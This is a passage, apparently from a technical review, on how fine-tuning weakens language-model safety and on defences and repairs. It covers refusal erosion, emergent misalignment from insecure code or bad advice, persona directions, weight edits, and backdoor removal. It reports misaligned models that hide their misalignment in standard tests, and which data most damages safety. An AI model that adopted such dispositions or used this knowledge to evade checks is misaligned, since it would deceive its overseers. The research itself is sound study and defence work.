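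They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
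| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to damage safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 examples of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 answers to harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

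In Qwen3, training on a hundred mathematics problems damaged safety almost as much as training on a hundred pieces of risky financial advice. In LLaMA, LoRA training on mathematics or dialogue summaries did no damage, which suggests that the damage is not inevitable. Some of the difference may come from the training settings, since the learning rate for Qwen3 was twice as high. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset substantially reduced the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did.

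Springer and colleagues also computed their overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each finished update. When they trained all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had scores similar to those of the harmful answers, and the three benign datasets scored much lower. But the score failed to flag the selected Alpaca examples, which raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. Mathematics counted as benign, although it raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42. The score seems to track how bad the training data looks at least as well as it tracks how harmful the model becomes.

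Under LoRA, which most people use to fine-tune open models, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, which makes the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that curvature coupling matters more when an update has to be low-rank. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

Even where the score works, it doesn't test the main idea, because it is calculated from the finished update. A high score could come from an update that bent towards the sensitive directions during training or from one that pointed at them from the start.

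### Overlap from the first step

Many harmless updates probably overlap with safety-related weights from the start. A weight matrix's gradient is built from the matrix's inputs, so ordinary prompts that partly activate the weights for handling harmful requests also change those weights as soon as training begins. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on this overlap, proportional to the smallest singular value of the loss gradient at the layer's output. That value may be close to zero, so the bound shows that the overlap exists but not that it is large.

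The work on low-rank safety gradients found that safety gradients are often negatively correlated with gradients from useful tasks. In one setting in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), avoiding training examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 83% to 54.2%. Direct conflict therefore explains part of the damage, and bending of the path could explain some of the remaining 54.2%.

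The two explanations differ on how fast the damage grows. If the updates overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step, the distance moved along those directions grows with training time t and the damage with t², so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by four instead of 16. One could check this by saving the model every few steps and measuring its loss on safe answers. The sudden failures that Springer and colleagues cite in support of their law are weaker evidence, because a refusal rate can drop abruptly even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

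Some explanations don't involve the geometry of weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which is much larger than safety training.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, looked for the overlap in activations. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. In each layer, they had picked out 32 directions that captured the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, along with other large variations in the activations. When fine-tuning moved LlamaGuard's activations, the part of the movement within these directions was 51% as long as the whole, compared with about 9% for random movement in a space of 4,096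 dimensions. But these were also among the directions in which activations vary most, so any training might move them that way.

In IBM's Granite Guardian, the figure was 77%, and refusals fell from 85% to zero. But none of the model's answers to the 20 test prompts counted as compliance either, and the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical. This looks more like general damage to the model than a loss of refusal behavior alone. A training penalty on movement along the 32 directions, weighted by their estimated importance, kept refusals at 75%.

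### Protective methods as tests

If fine-tuning damages safety by moving the model along sensitive directions, then blocking that movement should prevent the damage. SaLoRA, the method of Li and colleagues, does this on the output side of each layer. It runs the original model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and finds the 32 strongest directions, U, in the layer's outputs. During fine-tuning, it multiplies everything the LoRA update adds to the output by

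C = I − UUᵀ

which removes the part along those directions.

After Alpaca training, SaLoRA reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.7% to 3.5% in Llama 2 7B, and from 11.7% to 2.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral the share fell from 82.5% to 31.7%, below the 47.8% that the model started with. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the original Llama 2's activations. Ordinary LoRA training lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than ten percentage points in every layer, while SaLoRA training barely changed it. Llama 2 also scored higher on commonsense questions after SaLoRA training, at 62.9% against 59.2% after ordinary LoRA. But this required a special starting point for the LoRA matrices, and without it the model learned the task less well than with ordinary LoRA.

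Zhang and colleagues, in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, block the movement on the input side instead. Their method, GuardSpace, collects the inputs X that harmful prompts produce at each layer and builds a projection P that sends them to zero. It then replaces the LoRA update BA with BAP, so that

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

where W′ is the frozen part of the layer's weights. Whatever B and A learn, the layer treats those inputs as it did before. If the equation holds in every layer, the whole network gives the same output on those prompts, however far its weights have moved. In practice it can hold only approximately. The 520 prompts probably contain more tokens than the 4,096 input dimensions of a Llama 2 layer, in which case no direction is exactly free of them.

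GuardSpace is a useful test of Springer and colleagues' claim that projections of this kind give only temporary protection because curvature bends the training path back toward the sensitive directions. In the two-weight example, the claim is true if one corrects only the first gradient. But if one removes the y component from every gradient, y stays at zero for any value of c. Curvature can cause a projection applied throughout training to fail only if the sensitive directions change.

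GuardSpace sets its projection before training and never updates it. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on mathematics for eight epochs, or passes through the data. The success rate of harmful requests stayed close to its minimum throughout with the projection, but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it. If the sensitive directions rotated during this training, they did not rotate enough to make the fixed projection ineffective.

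Most of these experiments mixed harmful examples into the training data, so they test the defence harder but show less directly how harmless data does damage. When 10% of the data was harmful, 56% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were unsafe after ordinary LoRA training and 3.6% after GuardSpace. Removing the projection from GuardSpace raised its rate to 52%, while removing its special starting point for the update raised it only to 5.2%. Training on clean data did much less damage. The original model gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% after ordinary training and 2.8% after GuardSpace.

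The protection also depends on the prompts the projection covers. With 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of answers were still unsafe, but with more than 220, the share fell to 4–6%. Accuracy on the mathematics stayed about the same, which suggests that the model did not need the blocked directions to learn the mathematics.

### Why AsFT can do the opposite

AsFT seems to contradict these methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define the alignment direction as the weights of the aligned model minus those of its unaligned version. They then penalise the part of each fine-tuning update that is orthogonal to this direction:

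loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW_⊥‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. SaLoRA and GuardSpace push updates away from safety features, while AsFT pushes them towards the alignment direction. Yet AsFT also reduced unsafe answers, from 17.6% to 4.0% on news classification with 10% harmful data, without lowering accuracy.

The methods are compatible because safety need not be fragile along the direction in which alignment moved the weights. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe. In Llama 2, they could move the weights about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was 44 in Qwen2 and 67 in Gemma 2. Moving all the way back along the alignment direction would restore the unaligned model, but small steps have little effect on safety.

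Suppose a model has three weights. Alignment training moved them along (1, 0, 0), movement along (0, 1, 0) changes the model's refusals, and movement along (0, 0, 1) has no effect on safety. A method that protects safety features blocks only movement along (0, 1, 0), while AsFT penalises movement along both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both prevent the harmful movement, but AsFT also restricts a harmless one.

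This extra restriction may explain much of AsFT's success. Yang and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction. If this is a single direction in weight space, over 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared length is orthogonal to it. Penalising the orthogonal part is then almost the same as penalising the whole update, which keeps any model close to its starting point. However, the published formula projects each weight matrix separately and may allow a wider range of directions than a single one.

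As a check, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead and found that unsafe answers stayed frequent. But if updates have almost no component in that direction, the penalty barely affects them. A better control would penalise everything orthogonal to a random direction. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on mathematics with 10% harmful data, AsFT left 14.4% of answers unsafe, against 3.6% for GuardSpace, and was slightly less accurate (26% against 28%). Blocking the inputs that harmful prompts produce seems more precise.

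### Whether safety is destroyed or displaced

When fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, it may have erased what the model learned about refusing, or it may have changed a few weights so that a mostly intact refusal mechanism no longer takes effect. Repairing such models gives some evidence about which happened.

*LSSF* repairs a model by adding part of a safety vector to its weights. To get this vector, it fine-tunes the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and subtracts the resulting weights from the aligned ones. It then runs the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, finds the strongest directions in each layer's outputs, and projects the safety vector onto them. The repaired weights are

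θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + αPδ_safe

where δ_safe is the safety vector, P is the projection and α sets the strength. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on two text classification tasks, compared with RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole vector.

| Repair | News: refusals | News: accuracy | Yahoo Answers: refusals | Yahoo Answers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
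| None | 4% | 86% | 4% | 63% |
| RESTA, whole vector | 51% | 69% | 33% | 25% |
| LSSF, projected vector | 100% | 85% | 100% | 64% |

The whole vector evidently contained changes that damaged the new skill, and the projection removed them. The whole vector did much better in Qwen2.5 7B, with a 99% refusal rate and no loss of accuracy on the news task. So the benefit of projecting varies between models.

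LSSF's safety vector comes from outside the fine-tuned model, so adding it could restore refusals even if fine-tuning had completely erased the changes made by safety training. LSSF's success therefore doesn't show that safety was still present in the fine-tuned model. The vector also seems to have added caution as well as restoring it, because the repaired Llama refused more often than the original aligned model, which refused 87% of requests from the same benchmark in another of the paper's tests.

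But the repair's success suggests that most of the mechanism behind refusals survived fine-tuning and stayed in the same directions. The added vector changes each layer's output only along directions that were already strong in the aligned model, so it would probably not work if the rest of the mechanism had disappeared or moved to other directions.

A repair is better evidence for displacement when it needs less outside information. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a single safety example for a few epochs fully restored safety without making the models less useful, however many harmful examples they had been fine-tuned on. One refusal can't teach a model which of thousands of other requests are harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge. This is strong evidence for displacement, at least of the knowledge behind refusals, although the harmful fine-tuning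 had removed the tendency to act on that knowledge.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that fine-tuning shifts safety without erasing it. As evidence that the safety mechanism stayed intact, they report a correlation of 0.992 between Llama 2 7B's losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after training on ordinary ones. The correlation was only 0.056 on the kind of data used for training.

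The correlation can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't change when the loss on every example shifts by the same amount. If training lowered the loss on every harmful text equally, the model would find them all more likely, but the correlation would still be exactly 1. In Llama 3 8B, the average loss on harmful text did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09, while the correlation was 0.995. A high correlation shows that the same texts remained relatively hard to predict, which may have little to do with refusals.

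Their repair method is more informative. It takes the gradient that raises the loss on harmful examples and multiplies it by the inverse of the Hessian for the data whose performance they want to keep:

Δ = H_retain⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

This makes the update larger in directions where the retained task's loss is flat and smaller where it is steep. The repaired Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 3.0% of requests, compared with 8.1% for SaLoRA in the same test, and kept similar performance on the new task. The method may have taught the model a new tendency to avoid harmful text instead of recovering the old refusals. One could test this by giving the same brief safety training to a model that had lost its refusals and to one that had never had them, and comparing how quickly each learned to refuse.

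## The shape of misalignment updates and attempts to edit them out

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour in areas far removed from the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the model seems to have picked up on the intent behind the code.

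Emergent misalignment is an extreme failure of weight disentanglement, because an update learned on one kind of input changes the model's answers on many others. If all such updates moved the weights in a similar way, a developer might be able to find the shared part and subtract it while keeping whatever else the model learned from fine-tuning.

### The test models

Much of the research uses open models that researchers misalign on purpose. Turner and colleagues (2025) released three such models. They made each one by training a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A separate model scores their answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

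The simplest test models use rank-one LoRA. The geometry of a rank-one update is easy to examine because each matrix's update has only one input direction and one output direction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, with a large scaling factor of 256.

Low rank may itself encourage broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank one, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training amplifies a bad character that the model can already represent. The higher-rank adapters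 also fitted the training data better, so rank was not the only difference. When the training data was bad medical advice, however, training all the weights did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers.

The effect is also less reliable than the early results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. In Nadaf's own experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Training on openly harmful advice produces the clearest results.

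The kind of task in the training data affects how far the misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained a separate model on each combination. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. An update trained on bad medical advice may therefore have more to do with giving advice than with medicine.

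### Whether separate misaligned updates are alike

Misaligned models that learned from different data seem to rely on some of the same parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on the medical, financial and sports data. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention layers, by copying each head's output from the misaligned model into the original model and measuring how far this moved the activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top-five lists would be less than one in a thousand.

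Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, although the test used only nine prompts. Outputs from the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. But shared heads do not imply similar task vectors, because two updates can change the same head in orthogonal ways. The replacement also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, so it isn't a weight edit.

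A few studies have compared the weights themselves. Nadaf reports that Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping low-rank subspaces. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Fierro and Roger (2026) found shared misaligned directions in weight space. Orgad and colleagues' own pruning experiments suggest that the weights behind misalignment from one kind of bad advice often matter for misalignment from another.

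Such overlaps need to be compared with harmless fine-tuning, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that even harmful and useful updates overlap heavily. Two misaligned updates may overlap just because both come from short training runs on the same model.

Nadaf extracted the eight output directions, out of 5,120, along which the updates of Turner and colleagues' three test models wrote most strongly. Nadaf calls these directions the write core. In a new LoRA fine-tune on risky financial advice, the write core accounted for 17.1% of the squared size of the B matrices, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance.

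The new fine-tune therefore shared a good deal with the earlier ones, though 83% of its update's squared size lay outside the core. Some of the overlap may come from the subject instead of the misalignment, because one of the earlier fine-tunes was also trained on risky financial advice. Nadaf did not build a similar core from harmless fine-tunes, which could show how much of the overlap comes from fine-tuning in general.

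Drake and Eberstadt asked instead whether updates write along a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in the model's activations. They scored each update by dividing the share of its squared size along this direction by the share expected by chance, so a random update would score about 1. For Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA training on insecure code scored 3.7, LoRA training on secure code 1.7, and training all the weights on insecure code 1.4. Because the model has 5,120 output dimensions, even a score of 3.7 means that only about 0.07% of the update's squared size lay along the direction. When they used a misalignment direction built independently of their test answers, no update scored above 1.5.

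Nadaf also looked at the first step of training, before the weights have changed at all. The test uses a misalignment margin, defined for each question as

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

for two fixed answers of similar length. If u is the first training step, the inner product ⟨∇margin, u⟩ is the rate at which the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. For the same code, this rate was about 7% higher under the insecure framing than under the educational one. But the average cosine between the step and the gradient was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat. Both are thousands of times larger than for a random step, so this kind of overlap mostly reflects training on real text of any sort.

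### A persona subspace in the activations

The pattern is clearer in the activations than in the weights. Nadaf measured how each of the three published test models' activations differed from those of the original Qwen2.5-14B. The shifts scored 0.90 out of 1 for sharing a direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

To find out where this direction came from, Nadaf looked for it in the original model. The method runs a fixed answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing its author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the author as cautious. Because the answer is the same, any difference in the activations over its words comes from the description of the author. Collecting these differences for medicine, finance, sports and code gave four subspaces with four directions each. Their average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008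 for random subspaces. The original model therefore already represents a reckless author in a similar way across unrelated subjects. Nadaf calls this shared structure a persona subspace.

Nadaf then removed a version of this subspace, with up to four directions at each of three layers, from the activations during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. At each of those layers, the activation h became

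h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the persona directions. The removal applied only during training, so the finished model ran normally. A separate pair of experiments left the activations alone and filtered the gradient, so that the weights could not be updated along the persona directions, or could be updated only along them. The gradient experiments trained only two matrices per layer and have their own baseline. Narrow behaviour in the table is the share of answers to financial questions that were reckless.

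| Fine-tuning on risky financial advice | Broadly misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona directions removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| LoRA on two matrices per layer | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona directions removed from the gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only persona directions kept in the gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

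Removing the persona directions from the activations prevented broad misalignment completely, but the model also didn't learn to give reckless financial advice. A developer would usually be glad to lose that disposition. It would be a loss of capability if the model could no longer write a reckless character when asked, but Nadaf did not test for that. Nadaf also scored the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment, so any change that made every answer well behaved would have reduced the measured narrow behaviour to zero.

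Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that editing out misalignment can leave a narrow skill intact when the skill isn't itself a form of bad advice. Nadaf reports that they removed a single misalignment direction from the activations while training a model on insecure code. The model still learned the coding task, and broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%.

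Nadaf's random control removed the same number of directions, but random directions carry much less of the model's activity than the persona directions do. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that removing four other heavily used directions would also have disrupted training. Adding the leading persona direction to the activations of the original model, which had never been fine-tuned, gives better evidence that these directions are specific to misalignment. As more of the direction was added, misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect over that range.

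Removing the subspace was much less effective once the model had become misaligned. In one of the published test models, removing it while the model generated answers reduced misalignment only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Misalignment may come to depend on more than this subspace as training continues, or removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention.

### Why an activation direction is not a weight direction

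Removing the same directions from the activations and from the gradient had very different effects, probably because of how transformers pass information forward. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read. A weight update that writes along one direction can therefore cause later layers to write along another.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, a and p, and p determines whether the model acts recklessly. For an input x, an early layer adds wx to a. A later layer, which training doesn't change, adds the value of a to p. If fine-tuning changes w from 0 to 1, the update writes only along a and is orthogonal to p, but p still rises by x. Removing the p component from the gradient therefore has no effect. Removing p from the activations after the later layer blocks the change.

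To find the weights that control p, one has to differentiate p with respect to the weights:

∂p/∂w = x

This is nonzero, so it correctly identifies w. In a real model, the same calculation would start from a persona direction in the activations and work back through the layers to every weight that affects it. Nadaf describes this calculation but does not carry it out. The gradient experiments and the later weight edits simplified it by treating a direction in the activations as if it were also the output direction of the relevant weights.

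Earlier work on a rank-one test model fits this explanation. As Nadaf recounts, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a cosine of only 0.04 between the update's write direction and the misalignment direction in the activations. The changes that the two directions caused in later layers became more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. An update can thus produce a disposition even when it is almost orthogonal to that disposition's direction in the activations.

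The kind of intervention also matters. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of a misalignment direction from the activations during training on bad medical advice, instead of setting the component to zero. This raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version, while subtracting random directions caused no increase. A plausible explanation is that training pushed the model further towards the direction to compensate, and the extra push remained once the subtraction stopped.

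### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights without further training. Each changed the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, by removing directions found in the activations:

W_edited = (I − UUᵀ)W

The columns of U are the directions to remove. Only one of the three edits was applied to misaligned models. The other two changed the original Qwen2.5-14B to test whether editing could remove its potential for misalignment in advance.

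The edit to the misaligned models is the closest to negation, since it subtracted the part of each update ΔW that wrote along 12 persona directions. This part made up only 0.3% of the update. If that figure refers to squared size, as seems likely, removing 12 random directions out of 5,120 would take out almost as much, 0.23% on average. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the edit lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. The edit lowered the margin for the narrow behaviour by 0.12 to 0.27 nats. Deleting the whole adapter would have restored the original model exactly, so the experiment shows only that this small part of the update was the wrong one to remove.

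In another edit, Nadaf tried to separate a disposition from a related capability. Nadaf found a direction in the original model for being a misaligned assistant and a set of directions for portraying a bad character on request, then removed only the part of the first that was orthogonal to the second. If the two were separable, this should have reduced misalignment without affecting the ability to portray bad characters. But the misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46, a difference well within the range of chance.

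Almost 99% of the length of the misalignment direction was orthogonal to the directions for portraying bad characters. The prediction from this geometry, that removing the orthogonal part would selectively reduce misalignment, failed. However, the original model is hardly ever misaligned, so there was little misalignment to remove.

The remaining edit cleared the 12 persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream at three of the original model's 48 layers. When Nadaf searched the edited model's activations for the persona subspace again, about 97% of the subspace found lay inside the space the edit had cleared. The other 45 layers could still write along the persona directions, so these remained visible in the activations. Nadaf describes the subspace as having "re-formed", but no training took place between the edit and the search.

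Nadaf says the three edits failed because the chosen weight directions have "roughly chance overlap" with the misalignment direction. That claim rests on an earlier measurement whose data no longer exist, although the 0.3% share is consistent with it. All three edits used the same shortcut from activations to weights, so they are closer to one failed approach than to three independent failures.

Nadaf's measurements are also a weakness, because the three experiments measured only margins between fixed answers and never had the models write their own. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on harmful data from four subjects raised a similar margin by 44.4 nats, and training on harmless data raised it by 38.0. But a judge rated 26.9% of the answers from the model trained on harmful data as misaligned, compared with only 1.0% from the model trained on harmless data. A change of a fraction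 of a nat in such a margin is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave.

### Testing for removal or suppression

Even an edit that stops misaligned answers may only have suppressed the disposition, leaving it easy to bring back. Nadaf proposes a test for this. It adds the leading persona direction, û, to the activations in increasing doses:

h → h + αsû

Here s is the typical size of an activation at that layer, so α = 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. The onset dose is the smallest α that raises the misalignment margin at least 4 nats above its value at α = 0. An edit that removes the disposition should raise the onset dose or make the margin rise more slowly with dose. If the edit only suppresses the disposition, the model should respond to the dose as readily as before.

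Nadaf applied the test to the original model before and after clearing the 12 directions. The onset dose was 0.15 both times. The margin rose by 62.9 nats per unit of dose before the edit and 76.4 after it, so the edited model was slightly easier to misalign. A random direction never reached the threshold. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

But the edit had little chance of passing this test. It stopped certain matrices from writing along the persona directions, and the test then added such a direction to the activations just after those matrices. The layers that respond to the direction were almost unchanged, so they would probably respond in much the same way as before. The test can show that the model still reacts to the persona direction, but not whether it has become less likely to produce that direction by itself.

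The standard is also demanding. The original model, which was never misaligned, has an onset dose of 0.15, so a perfectly restored model would have the same onset dose. For a developer trying to undo bad fine-tuning, the useful comparison is with the original model. A repaired model that becomes misaligned at a lower dose than the original, or after less retraining, probably retains some effect of the fine-tuning. Nadaf did not run this comparison on a repaired model.

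Changing the prompt can also reveal suppression. Askin and colleagues found that further training on aligned answers from almost any subject and task reduced emergent misalignment to near zero. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that three common remedies could make a model look aligned in standard tests while leaving it broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues. The remedies were mixing harmless data into the training set, training the model on helpful and harmless answers afterwards, and telling the model during training that bad behaviour is wanted, so that it behaves well without that instruction. The cues that trigger misalignment are hard to predict, so a low misalignment score on ordinary questions doesn't show that the misalignment has been removed.

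When Nadaf tried one such prompt on the edited model, the misalignment margin rose. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it crossed the onset threshold.

### Blocking the shared weight directions

The write core is a more promising target than the persona directions because it comes from the updates themselves. Nadaf tested it by running a new fine-tune on risky financial advice and preventing the update from writing along the eight core directions at any layer. The share of the update inside the core fell from 17.1% to 0.08%.

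| Constraint during training | Misalignment margin | Misaligned answers | Margin for portraying bad characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34.61 | 22.6% | 9.31 |
| Eight core directions blocked | −35.15 | 20.9% | 3.50 |
| Eight random directions blocked | −34.76 | not judged | 9.56 |

Blocking the core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. When results are grouped by question, as Nadaf prefers, the evidence for any reduction is borderline (p = 0.052). Evidently, training could still make the model misaligned without the core. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues froze the weights behind refusals, fine-tuning still weakened refusals.

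The constraint had a larger effect on the model's willingness to write villains' dialogue or explain malware on request. The margin for these tasks fell by almost two thirds. This margin compares a capable answer in character with a refusal, so the model may have lost some of the ability or just become more inclined to refuse. Either way, the core seems to matter more for portraying bad characters than for becoming misaligned. Nadaf tested only a complete block, so it is unclear whether a weaker one would give a better trade-off.

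Nadaf also measured how sensitive the original model's predictions are to small movements along the core. This sensitivity, measured as curvature summed over the core's eight directions, was 6.9 times as high as for random directions. An edit along the core would therefore tend to change the model's other predictions more than a random edit of the same length, so removing the core could damage its other abilities. But harmless fine-tuning may also move the model along high-curvature directions, and Nadaf did not measure a core from harmless updates for comparison.

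None of this establishes that misalignment is inseparable from the rest of an update. The results come from one researcher working with one model, and the edits after training used weight directions with little connection to the updates that caused the misalignment. Nadaf blocked the write core during training, when the model could learn a way around it, but never removed it from a finished update:

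ΔW_edited = (I − CCᵀ)ΔW

where the columns of C are the eight core directions. This edit would remove far more of the update than the 0.3% that Nadaf subtracted, and the model would have no chance to adapt. A fair trial would compare it with removing a core built from harmless fine-tunes, and would judge the answers the edited models actually write.

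## Whether near-orthogonality makes a disposition cheap to remove

Updates for different tasks often have cosines near zero, which suggests that a developer could subtract a bad disposition and keep everything else. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The developer can isolate the disposition's update, τ_d.
2. τ_d is nearly orthogonal to the capability's update, τ_c.
3. Orthogonal updates do not interfere.
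4. Subtracting τ_d removes the disposition and does not merely suppress it.

Removal is easy if all four are true. It may still be easy if one is false, because there are many ways to edit a model's weights besides subtracting an update.

### Isolating the disposition's update

A disposition is easiest to isolate when it came from a separate stage of training and the developer kept the weights from before that stage. The developer can then subtract the stage's whole update, but this also deletes everything else the model learned in it.

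Researchers can separate the two more cleanly for a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoored image model might label ordinary pictures correctly but give the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small patch added as the trigger. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model with a backdoor and another without it on the same task, then subtracted the second model's weights from the first's. Most of what both models learned about the task should cancel, leaving a vector for the backdoor.

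A defender usually has only the backdoored model and no clean twin to subtract. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, therefore estimated the backdoor's direction by training the model a little further on triggered pictures with the attacker's label:

τ̂ = θ_after extra training − θ_backdoored

They then subtracted ατ̂ from the backdoored model, choosing the strength α by trial. The method assumes that reversing the direction in which more training strengthens the backdoor will remove it. It worked on backdoors that already succeeded more than 90% of the time, although Ilharco and colleagues had warned that further training gives no clear direction when a model already shows a behaviour strongly.

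*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) writes a poisoned update as the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part. Any vector can be split into two in infinitely many ways, so the equation does not guarantee that the parts affect behaviour separately. To test whether they do, Abdelraheem and colleagues defined the clean part as what remained after subtracting the backdoor part, and found a low disentanglement error between the two over a wide range of strengths. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that complete isolation is impractical because clean and triggered images pass through the same final layer. But in its experiments, a model could learn either the clean task or the backdoor first, then learn the other and keep both.

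A disposition is harder to isolate when part of it predates the update. Pawlak and colleagues found that the most persistent attacks exploit weaknesses in the pretrained model. The attacker designs a trigger that already fools that model, and fine-tuning only makes the trigger more reliable. These triggers had some effect even on models merged entirely from clean ones, so deleting the attacker's update could not have removed the weakness completely. The same problem could arise in a language model that learned to represent reckless characters during pretraining, as the model Nadaf studied did.

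### Orthogonal updates that interfere

Near-orthogonality is the easiest premise to satisfy, because almost any two updates to billions of weights are nearly orthogonal. But it doesn't determine whether a capability survives when the disposition is removed. Two capabilities can have the same update, orthogonal to the disposition's, and only one of them may survive the removal.

Suppose a model outputs f(x) = θ·x and has two weights, both starting at zero. A developer first trains the disposition on the input (0, 1) with a target of 1, which gives the update (0, 1). The developer then trains a capability that uses only the first input feature in one version of the example and both features in the other.

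| | Uses the first feature | Uses both features |
|---|---|---|
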